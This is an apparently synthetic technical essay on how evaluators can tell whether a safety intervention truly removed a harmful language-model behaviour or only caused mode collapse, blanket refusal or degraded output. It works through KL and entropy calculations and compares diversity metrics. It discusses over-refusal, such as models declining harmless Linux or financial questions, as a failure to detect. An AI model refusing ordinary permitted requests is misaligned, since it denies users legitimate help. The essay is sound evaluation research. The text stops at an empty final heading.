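# Telling targeted behavior removal apart from general loss of output diversity in language models

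## Why a falling rate of bad behavior has several possible explanations

Developers often modify a large language model to stop one target behavior, such as giving instructions for a crime or completing sentences with a stereotype. To check whether this safety intervention worked, they count how often the behavior appears on a fixed test before and after the change. A lower count can mean targeted removal, where the behavior is gone and the model's other outputs are unchanged. But the count also falls when the model gives fewer kinds of answers to every prompt, refuses too much, or is too impaired to answer. Developers need other measurements to tell these cases apart.

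### How a language model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a distribution over answers to any question, some common and some very rare.

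The measured rate of a bad behavior depends on how tokens are picked, even when the model stays the same. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so an improbable one sometimes appears. A behavior that sampling would produce one time in twenty can therefore have a measured rate of zero under greedy decoding. Most chatbots sample, with a setting called temperature. The program divides the model's raw scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" in the textbook example rises from 44% to 59% and "that" drops from 8% to 2%. At 0.1, "all" rises to 95% and the last two words fall to almost zero. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

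### How developers shape and alter the distribution

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text more readily than it answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, replies in only two sentences.

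That further training, called post-training, has several parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of answers. A newer form of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem.

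Much safety training uses these same tools. Jurafsky and Martin show a preference pair in which a user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted answer is a refusal, and the rejected one starts explaining fake expense reports. Capability gains since January 2025 have also come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). So a new version of a model may well differ from the old one in safety, ability and style at once, and a change in its harmful-answer rate could come from any of these.

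Other interventions, such as unlearning, aim more narrowly. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as the targeted removal of specific knowledge while preserving all other capabilities. Under-forgetting leaves knowledge that resurfaces when someone paraphrases the question, while over-forgetting removes unrelated knowledge along with the target. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) reserves the term for a stricter standard, making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data in question. By that standard, teaching a model to refuse does not count as unlearning. The distinction matters because a test that only counts disclosures gives the same score to a model that lacks the knowledge and a model that withholds it.

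Activation steering changes a model's behavior without retraining. It adds a learned direction to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, to push the output toward or away from some behavior. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering for one behavior affected others, across 67 behaviors and three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering behavior A could shift B even though steering B did not affect A. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) had concluded that no reliable toolbox existed for cleanly removing specific information from a model. It listed the absence of side effects on unrelated tasks among the things a good unlearning method should achieve.

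### One test result, four different models

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 harmful requests, samples one answer to each, and finds that 50 of the answers (5%) are harmful. Suppose also that every request has about the same 5% chance of getting a harmful answer and otherwise gets a refusal. After an intervention, the developer repeats the test and finds no harmful answers. At least four quite different models could have produced that result.

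One possible explanation is that the model no longer gives the harmful answers and otherwise behaves as it did before, which is what the developer hoped for.

A second model has undergone mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few typical answers where many would be valid. Without targeting harm, the intervention moved probability on every prompt toward the answer that was already most common, which on these prompts was a refusal. If the choice between refusing and complying came down to a single token, with odds of 95 to 5, halving the temperature would cut the harmful rate from 5% to about 0.3% without any training. This drop depends on the assumption of even spread, because on a request where the harmful answer had been the most common, the same concentration would make harm more frequent.

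The rate of bad behavior can also fall because a model refuses requests of all kinds. If it refuses enough of them, it will score perfectly on any test made up only of harmful requests. Over-refusal is a long-standing complaint about chatbots. Lambert recalls that some models in 2023 declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program, and adds that deployment settings were partly responsible, along with training.

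The last model is broken, so its text loops, drifts or makes no sense, and a grader looking for usable harmful instructions finds none. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and floods of special characters among the symptoms of models that developers have optimized too hard. Steering can do similar damage. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), stronger steering can push activations away from the range the model has learned to turn into fluent text. The output then becomes less fluent and more repetitive, and its perplexity (roughly, how improbable the text is under a language model) rises.

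On the original test these four models are indistinguishable. Five further measurements should separate them:

| Measurement | Targeted removal | Mode collapse | Refusal of nearly everything | General degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests close to the harmful ones | Answers as before | Mostly answers, but refuses where refusal was already the commonest response | Refuses | Unusable answers |
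| Unrelated tasks | Scores as before | Single-try scores steady or even higher | Low scores, through refusals | Low scores, through errors |
| Diversity on harmless prompts | As before | Much lower | Very low, one refusal after another | Hard to predict: low for looping text, high for random text |
| Many repeated samples of each harmful request | Still no harmful answers | An occasional harmful answer, unless the collapse is total | Refusals throughout | Broken text throughout, perhaps with a usable fragment |
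| Coherence of the text | Normal | Normal, if formulaic | Normal | Poor |

The row on nearby harmless requests is there because damage tends to be local. *PreUnlearn* (Su, 2026) measured how unlearning affects other knowledge. The harm was strongest for knowledge close in meaning to the material to be forgotten and weakened with distance, but it extended beyond the subject. An evaluator who checks only remote tasks, such as arithmetic after an intervention on chemistry, is testing where the damage is likely to be smallest.

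Sampling each prompt repeatedly can reveal harmful answers that a single pass misses. Suppose collapse has left a harmful answer with a probability of 0.05% on each draw. The developer's test of 1,000 answers would then find no harmful ones about six times in ten, while a user who asks one of those questions a thousand times would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one. Repeated sampling does little to distinguish targeted removal from blanket refusal, since both should keep giving zero harmful answers, but testing on harmless prompts can distinguish them.

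Diversity measures can mislead when nobody checks the quality of the answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) suppressed the written reasoning of models trained to reason before answering. Accuracy on math fell by 18 to 32 points or percent depending on the task, while one measure of logical disagreement between answers rose. They attributed the rise to a variety of wrong answers. A damaged model could also look diverse because its wrong answers vary.

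A single explanation seldom covers everything a real intervention does. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed a very small share of a model's weights, chosen because they supported harmful answers. Harmful answers fell sharply, even under attacks designed to bypass refusals, and scores on general benchmarks largely held. Removing a comparable random set of weights did not have the same effect, which is good evidence that the choice of weights mattered. But the altered models also refused harmless questions near sensitive topics, such as financial advice, more often. When the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse, harmful requests often produced incoherent text. The same intervention showed signs of targeted removal, over-refusal and degradation, depending on the prompt.

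### Less varied is not the same as less able

A model can become more accurate and less varied in the same round of training, which is evidence against treating collapse as a mild form of damage. Karouzos and colleagues tracked diversity through the post-training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model got 56% of single attempts right and the finished reasoning model got 93%. Yet after supervised fine-tuning alone, the answers kept only 36% of the base model's diversity in meaning. Sixteen samples from the finished model contained the equivalent of about 1.3 distinct answers.

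Some of that loss is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers when there are more ways to be wrong than right. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, compared with 38% on short programming problems. Most of the diversity lost on the programming problems therefore came from wrong answers.

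Diversity can also fall by one measure while rising by another. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes an earlier finding that, in open-ended programming, models trained on human preferences varied less in wording and syntax than base models but produced more programs that were both valid and different in meaning. This was mainly because more of their programs were valid.

Whether narrowing reduces ability depends on how many tries the user gets. With sixteen attempts at each GSM8K problem, every Olmo model, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. Post-training had made success more reliable without making many more problems solvable. With still more attempts, the base model can outperform the post-trained ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), every reinforcement learning method raised single-try accuracy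 on two harder math benchmarks, but three fell below the base model when the number of tries was large. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found that on GSM8K only single-try accuracy cleanly separated the training methods, and that it was highest for the method whose correct solutions were least diverse.

An accuracy score cannot replace a diversity score, even as a rough warning. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a case reported by another researcher, Pandey, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. Anyone watching only accuracy would have missed the drop, though one secondhand case is little evidence of how often this happens.

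### What hangs on the answer when a model is up for release

The person deciding whether to release a model wants to know how it will behave after the test, and the four explanations predict different behavior. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents that operate smartphones, at moments where the next tap could do harm, such as a screen asking for payment. It recorded whether each agent took the safe action, took the unsafe one, or did nothing useful. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10.4%, so the two look about equally safe if only harmful actions are counted. But Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases, while AutoGLM did so in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in the remaining 71.5%.

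Tang and colleagues call this sort of harmlessness brittle, because it may disappear as soon as the agent gets better at reading screens and carrying out actions. Similarly, the developer of the damaged model in the invented example will want to repair it before release, and the repair may bring back the harmful answers along with the fluency. Users of the refusing model will complain, the developer will loosen the refusals, and the 0% result will no longer apply to the version in use.

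Collapse is probably the easiest of the three failures to release by mistake, because the collapsed model is fluent and may score better than its predecessor on ordinary benchmarks. It may still give harmful answers, but rarely. If 1,000 independent samples contain no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests would give about 3,000 harmful answers, and anyone able to raise the temperature could make them more frequent.

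## What theory predicts for a targeted change and for a general one

A model can give zero harmful answers in 1,000 tries whether the harmful behavior was removed or only hidden, but probability shifts to different outputs in the two cases. Short calculations show how large the difference is and what an evaluator should expect to see in each case.

### The smallest change that removes a behavior

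For a single prompt, let π be the original model's probability distribution over all possible answers, B the set of answers that show the target behavior, and p their total probability. The simplest way to remove B is to delete those answers and scale up the rest until their probabilities add to one. Each remaining answer y then has probability π(y)/(1 − p), which is π conditioned on not-B, so any two permitted answers keep their relative odds. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that rates "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times as likely as the same sentence about Africa. The factor is still 100 after conditioning on a rule that both sentences satisfy. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning is the only method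 that preserves relative odds for all permitted outputs.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a new distribution q has moved from π. KL(q‖π) is the average of ln(q(y)/π(y)) over answers y drawn from q, measured in nats, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the conditioned model, the ratio q(y)/π(y) is 1/(1 − p) for every answer it can give, so the divergence is −ln(1 − p). Removing a behavior that occurs in 5% of answers gives a divergence of 0.051 nats.

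No other model that avoids B is closer to the original. If q never gives an answer in B, then for every answer it does give, π(y) equals (1 − p) times π(y | not-B). Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q‖π) = −ln(1 − p) + KL(q ‖ π conditioned on not-B).

The term −ln(1 − p) is the divergence that any successful removal must produce. The remaining divergence measures the untargeted change, and it is zero only for the ideal model.

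Suppose a prompt has twenty equally likely answers, one of them harmful. A perfect removal leaves the other nineteen equally likely, with a divergence of 0.051 nats. A model that always gives the same acceptable answer also has a harmful rate of zero, but its divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, of which 2.94 are untargeted.

Kim and colleagues compared two ways of getting Gemma-2B, a small language model, to write short texts containing the word "amazing" more often than its unprompted rate of about once in 435 tries. They discarded every text that lacked the word, so both methods met the target perfectly, but the untargeted change still differed between them. Training the model toward the ideal distribution gave texts with an average similarity in meaning of 0.372, close to the ideal's 0.365. Prompting for the word gave 0.488, and "amazing" clustered near the start of the texts.

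Most interventions reduce a behavior without eliminating it. If its rate falls from p to r, the KL divergence of the new model from the original is at least r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)). For a drop from 5% to 1%, this minimum is 0.025 nats. Any divergence beyond the minimum comes from changes among the answers that show the behavior or among those that don't. This follows from a general rule that *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) sets out for a different purpose.

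An evaluator with access to both models' probabilities can estimate these quantities by sampling answers from the modified model and scoring each one under both models. An easier reference point comes from sampling the original model and discarding the harmful answers. The remaining answers follow exactly the distribution that a perfect removal would produce, so the evaluator can compare the modified model's answers with them. If 5% of the original model's answers are harmful, this takes about 1.05 draws per accepted answer. The accuracy of the comparison is limited by the accuracy of the grader that decides which answers are harmful.

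An untargeted change can still be harmless or useful. A new polite opening phrase adds to the divergence, and so does an improvement in accuracy. A developer may also want the model to refuse plainly where the original gave an evasive half-answer, but conditioning would leave the half-answer in place.

### How much diversity a perfect removal takes away

Removing answers usually makes a model less varied, so an evaluator needs to know how large a loss is innocent. Entropy, the average of −ln π(y), is a standard measure of spread. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is 20 for twenty equally likely ones. The chain rule splits the entropy of π into three parts:

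H(π) = h(p) + p·H(B) + (1 − p)·H(not-B).

Here h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the behavior will appear, and H(B) and H(not-B) are the entropies of outputs with and without the behavior. A perfect removal leaves an entropy of H(not-B), so the entropy lost is h(p) + p·(H(B) − H(not-B)).

At p = 5%, h(p) is 0.199 nats. If the harmful and harmless answers are equally varied, removing the harmful ones lowers entropy by this amount, and the effective number of answers drops by 18%. But the result depends heavily on the prompt. If the only alternative to 100 equally likely harmful wordings is one stock refusal, a perfect removal eliminates all diversity. If a single harmful answer at 5% competes with more than about 53 equally likely acceptable ones, removing it raises entropy.

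Low diversity on harmful requests is therefore poor evidence of collapse. Harmless prompts are a much cleaner test. When p is zero, the ideal change causes no divergence and leaves entropy the same, so any narrowing on those prompts is untargeted.

### What collapse does to the same behavior

Sharpening is a simple model of mode collapse. It raises every probability to a power greater than one, then rescales the results so that they add to one. With harmful and harmless answers as the two classes and a power of three, a 5% probability of a harmful answer falls to 0.05³/(0.05³ + 0.95³), or about 0.015%, while a 60% probability rises to 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 77%.

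| Rate before | After perfect removal | After sharpening (third power) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.015% |
| 20% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 77% |
| 80% | 0% | 98.5% |

Collapse makes rare behaviors rarer and common ones more common, whereas targeted removal should lower the rates of both. An average over prompts can conceal this difference. If the harmful rate starts at 5% on 90 prompts and 60% on ten others, the average is 10.5%. After sharpening, the average is 7.7%, which looks like modest progress even though the rate on the ten worst prompts has risen. Evaluators should therefore sort prompts by their starting rate before comparing. They should also estimate that rate from one set of samples and measure the change with another, since prompts picked for an unusually high count will tend to show a fall even if the model hasn't changed.

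If a prompt produces the behavior with probability ρ, an evaluator who draws N independent samples has a 1 − (1 − ρ)^N chance of seeing it at least once. At the original rate of 5%, 59 samples give a 95% chance. At 0.015%, 1,000 samples give only about a 14% chance, and a 95% chance takes roughly 20,000.

Across many prompts, with one sample each, the corresponding chance is one minus the product of the (1 − ρ) terms. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that much of this risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high values of ρ. They used the highest values in a small test to extrapolate to a larger one. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In most of these experiments, they read the probability of a specific harmful output, or of a key word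 in it, directly from the model instead of drawing thousands of samples.

Kim and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Every answer therefore remains possible in principle, and a nonzero ρ does not by itself show that an intervention was untargeted. It is more useful to compare ρ with the rate expected from collapse alone. If training appears to have roughly cubed the odds on harmless two-way choices, the same change would produce a rate of 0.015% on requests where the rate began at 5%. A rate far below that would suggest that the intervention acted on harm in particular.

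The absence of a behavior from many samples doesn't rule out collapse either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts on which models should have chosen evenly among options. Models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between the raw scores exceeded 14 nats, so the odds against an acceptable option were above a million to one. Even at a temperature of 2, those odds would be about 1,100 to one.

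### Where the two-class picture goes wrong

Sharpening whole answers can nearly eliminate a majority behavior without targeting it, because real classes contain many answers and sharpening acts on each one separately. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 60%, split evenly among 100 wordings, and a single stock refusal has the other 40%. Cubing each answer's probability and rescaling cuts the harmful total to about 0.03%, because each harmful wording started at only 0.6%, far below the refusal's 40%.

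The reverse can also happen. If a single harmful answer has a probability of 5% and 1,000 harmless answers share the rest equally, the harmful answer rises to 99%. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) calls such answers low-entropy distractors, meaning outputs that are rare as a class but so uniform that one of them is the most probable single answer.

Lowering the temperature has yet another effect, because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power. In the example with 100 harmful wordings, suppose the first token determines whether the model complies, and the wordings differ only after that. At a temperature of one third, the harmful rate rises from 60% to 77%, as in the two-class table. The equivalent sharpening of whole answers, which cubes their probabilities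 and renormalizes, lowers the rate to 0.03%.

The prediction that common behaviors become more frequent under collapse is therefore reliable only when refusals and compliant answers are about equally varied, or when an early token decides between them and the sharpening acts token by token. Where refusals are much more uniform than compliant answers, collapse can look like targeted removal even on prompts that initially had a high rate of harmful answers. A rise in common behaviors is good evidence of collapse, but the lack of a rise is weaker evidence against collapse.

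### Why common training objectives narrow a model's outputs

Ordinary training does something like sharpening. Reinforcement learning pushes up the average reward r(y) of a model's answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that this average is highest when the model puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

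Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes the average of r(y) minus β·KL(q‖π), where π is now the model before this round of training and β sets the price of departing from it. The solution is

q*(y) = π(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add to one. To see why, rearrange this as r(y) = β ln(q*(y)/π(y)) + β ln Z and put it back into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β·KL(q‖q*). Since Z does not depend on q, the best choice is q = q*. (*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same derivation.) Dividing the solution for one answer by that for another removes Z:

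q*(y₁)/q*(y₂) = π(y₁)/π(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

This objective can remove a targeted behavior without narrowing the other outputs. If every permitted answer has a reward of 0 and every harmful one has a reward of −1, with β = 0.1, the odds of harm shrink by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A behavior that occurred 5% of the time then occurs around 0.0002% of the time, and the relative odds of the permitted answers do not change. Outputs narrow in practice because real rewards also favor some permitted answers over others.

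*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates how strong the effect is when the reward comes from human preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one harmless answer to another. The standard reward model represents this as a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Dividing by β = 0.1 and exponentiating gives a factor of 1.5¹⁰, about 58. If the starting model gave the two answers equal probability, the trained one gives the preferred answer about 98% of the time. If 80% of raters prefer it, the figure is 99.9999%. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and the effect is weakest at 0.1.

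Here the raters' majority decides which answer wins, even if the model originally favored another. This weakens the test based on common behaviors, because a common harmful behavior can fall sharply when raters object only to its style. Suppose harmful answers start at 60%, and raters disfavor them by 60 to 40 only because they are long-winded. The same factor of 58 reduces them to about 2.5%. Comparing them with equally long-winded harmless answers would reveal that style caused the drop.

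GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that start out equally likely makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. If two answers earn equal rewards, as correct answers to a math problem usually do, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model whatever the value of β, so an unusual correct method never becomes more likely relative to a common one.

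To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. This is more collapse than the formula for equal rewards implies, since the starting odds would be preserved and 2 would never overtake 1. Some of the narrowing probably came from the training process, in which an early lead can reinforce itself. The researchers then raised the reward for good answers that were unlikely under the starting model, by just enough to cancel its bias. Many runs then produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

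Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward and argues that the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports the second view, since a larger β gives less concentration on high-reward answers. Slocum and colleagues' underlying objection is that one number controls both closeness to the starting model and spread among answers, and they propose setting the two separately. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) defends the penalty more strongly, with a proof that it prevents mode collapse because every answer keeps some probability. This is true only in a narrow sense, since an answer can keep some probability and still almost never appear, for example at 0.0001%.

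### The pull toward typical text

The preference data may add its own bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people rating text tend to favor what is familiar and predictable, independently of its quality. They model the reward as true quality plus α times ln π(y), where π(y) is the probability the base model gives to answer y and serves as a measure of typicality. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness score, and raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

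With this reward, the solution for answers of equal quality becomes π(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. This is the same sharpening as in the two-class example, where the third power corresponds to α = 2β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power would be 6.7, but that number is only suggestive because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token and from helpfulness ratings, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer and the reward model's own scale. Harmful answers and refusals also usually differ in true reward, so on harmful requests any typicality bias acts in addition to the explicit penalty for harm.

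Better reward models would not necessarily preserve output diversity. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes, a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly also reproduces their preference for conventional answers. The paper adds that collapse is not inevitable, and that some models' outputs are more varied than the distribution they should match.

Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the prompt can recover much of the lost variety. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Models asked directly to name a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When the prompt asked for a distribution, Claude 4 Sonnet gave one close to the states'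 frequencies in a large pretraining corpus.

Answers that have almost disappeared under one form of question may still be easy to obtain under another, which gives safety evaluators a reason to vary the form of the request as well as the number of samples. Zhang and colleagues report that their method did not make models less safe, which suggests that refusals in those models did not depend on collapse alone.

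### Which assumptions trained models break

The formulas describe the end point of perfect training, and real training stops earlier. Some reinforcement learning also omits the KL penalty, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that training is then no longer equivalent to matching a target distribution. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in practice, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Researchers therefore need to measure the diversity loss at each stage of training rather than derive it from the formulas.

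An efficient model may also be unable to match the ideal distribution exactly. Kim and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, as is widely assumed, there are models and rules for which no efficient token-by-token model reproduces the conditioned distribution exactly. Blocking a forbidden word just as it would appear doesn't produce the same distribution, because the ideal model would also avoid the openings that lead up to the word. Kim and colleagues recommend combining training with a filter that rejects bad outputs as the model produces them.

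The theory's most important assumption for telling targeted removal from general change is that each prompt has a separate distribution of answers. Under this assumption, a reward that applies only to harmful requests doesn't change the answers to any other request. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing its answers to one prompt can also change its answers to others.

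## How output diversity is measured and what each metric misses

To check whether an intervention has narrowed a model's answers to untargeted prompts, evaluators usually sample several answers to each prompt and calculate how much they differ. The many metrics for this can rank the same sets of answers in opposite orders. Most also give high scores to random words, so a broken model can appear diverse.

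### Three sets of answers to score by hand

Suppose three models each answer the question "How was the film?" four times.

- One model gives a single opinion in different words: "It was great", "I loved it", "Really enjoyable film", "What a delight".
- Another gives four opinions in nearly the same words: "It was great", "It was awful", "It was long", "It was funny".
- The last one is broken: "Lamp quickly nor", "Purple seven although", "Beneath fork eleven", "Yes gravel unto".

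Every answer has three words, so length plays no part in the scores.

| Metric | One opinion, reworded | Four opinions | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more diverse) | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Contradiction between pairs | 0 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
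| Meaning clusters | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Different usable answers, as a share of all answers | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |

The embedding and Vendi scores are calculated from assumed similarities of 0.9 between any two rewordings, 0.4 between any two opinions and 0.1 between any two random strings. The contradiction and cluster scores are calculated as if the judge made no mistakes and treated random strings as unrelated.

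### Counting words

The simplest metrics count n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. The reworded opinion uses 11 different words out of 12, so its distinct-1 is 0.92. The four opinions use only six different words and score 0.50, the lowest of the three sets.

Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD:

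EAD = N / (V·[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

N is the number of different tokens, C the total number of tokens and V the vocabulary size. The denominator is the average number of different tokens in C random draws from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 30,522, 10,000 random draws give about 8,500 different tokens and 100,000 draws give about 29,400. Distinct-1 therefore drops from 0.85 to 0.29 even though the same process produced both texts, while EAD stays at about 1. Because random text counts as fully diverse under EAD, gibberish can still score high. The correction barely changes the scores of the three film sets, which have only 12 words each.

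Liu and colleagues compared distinct-1 and EAD with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles, the difference was smaller, with 0.62 for distinct-1 and 0.65 for EAD. EAD still declined with length on some data, including Twitter posts. Refusals are often shorter than the answers they replace, so a safety intervention can raise distinct-n merely by making answers shorter.

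BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its n-grams also occur in a reference translation. Self-BLEU applies the same metric to a model's answer, using the model's other answers as the references. In "It was awful", two of the three words and one of the two word pairs also occur in the other opinions, so the score is the geometric mean of 2/3 and 1/2, which is 0.58. BLEU normally includes sequences of up to four words, but these answers are too short for that. The rewordings share a single word and no pairs, so they score 0, as the random words do.

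### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. For n answers with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the mean embedding distance is

D = 1 − [2/(n(n − 1))]·Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the sum covers every pair once. This at least puts the reworded opinion below the four different ones. But an average over pairs discards a lot. Five copies each of two unrelated answers have a mean distance of 0.56, and so do ten different answers if each pair has a similarity of 0.44.

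The Vendi score can separate those two cases. *The Vendi Score* (2022), by Friedman and Dieng, takes the table of similarities between all pairs of n answers, divides it by n and computes the eigenvalues λ, which add to one. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). Like the measure in the previous section, it is an effective number of different answers, but it counts similar answers as partly the same. It ranges from 1 for identical answers to n for completely unrelated ones. The four film opinions have eigenvalues of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which give a score of 3.3. The two groups of five copies score 2.0, and the ten mildly different answers score 6.0.

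Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based metrics on simulated data and on Wikipedia topics. They separated three things that people call diversity: the number of categories, how evenly items are spread among them, and how different the categories are from one another. Mean pairwise distance is the most commonly used metric, but several others outperformed it on all three, and graph entropy did best overall. Their datasets had 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not hold for ten or twenty answers to one prompt.

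Another approach uses a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues define the similarity of two answers as the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions. Diversity is one minus the mean similarity. It is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated and above 1 when contradiction outweighs entailment. Among the four opinions, "great" contradicts "awful" and the other five pairs are roughly neutral, so the score is about 1 + 1/6, or 1.17. This measure rose as accuracy fell when they suppressed written reasoning. For longer answers, they compared sentences by position, so two texts that make the same points in a different order could look less alike than they are.

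The remaining approach clusters answers by meaning and counts the clusters. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. It has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as a request for a riddle or for a capital city in Africa. Each model answers each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. A classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if it finds no match.

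Counting clusters ignores how evenly the answers are spread among them. Semantic entropy accounts for this. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each cluster. Ten answers split nine to one and ten split five to five both form two clusters, but their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, equivalent to 1.4 and 2 equally common meanings. The difference matters for mode collapse, which usually makes an answer rare before it disappears from the samples.

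Cluster counts are only as reliable as the classifier that decides which answers are equivalent. The *NoveltyBench* classifier agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers 21% of the time, independently for each comparison, ten answers with the same meaning would produce about two clusters on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 clusters, so the classifier's error rate on near-duplicates must be below 21%. Even so, differences between scores near two deserve little weight.

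### How well the metrics match human judgment

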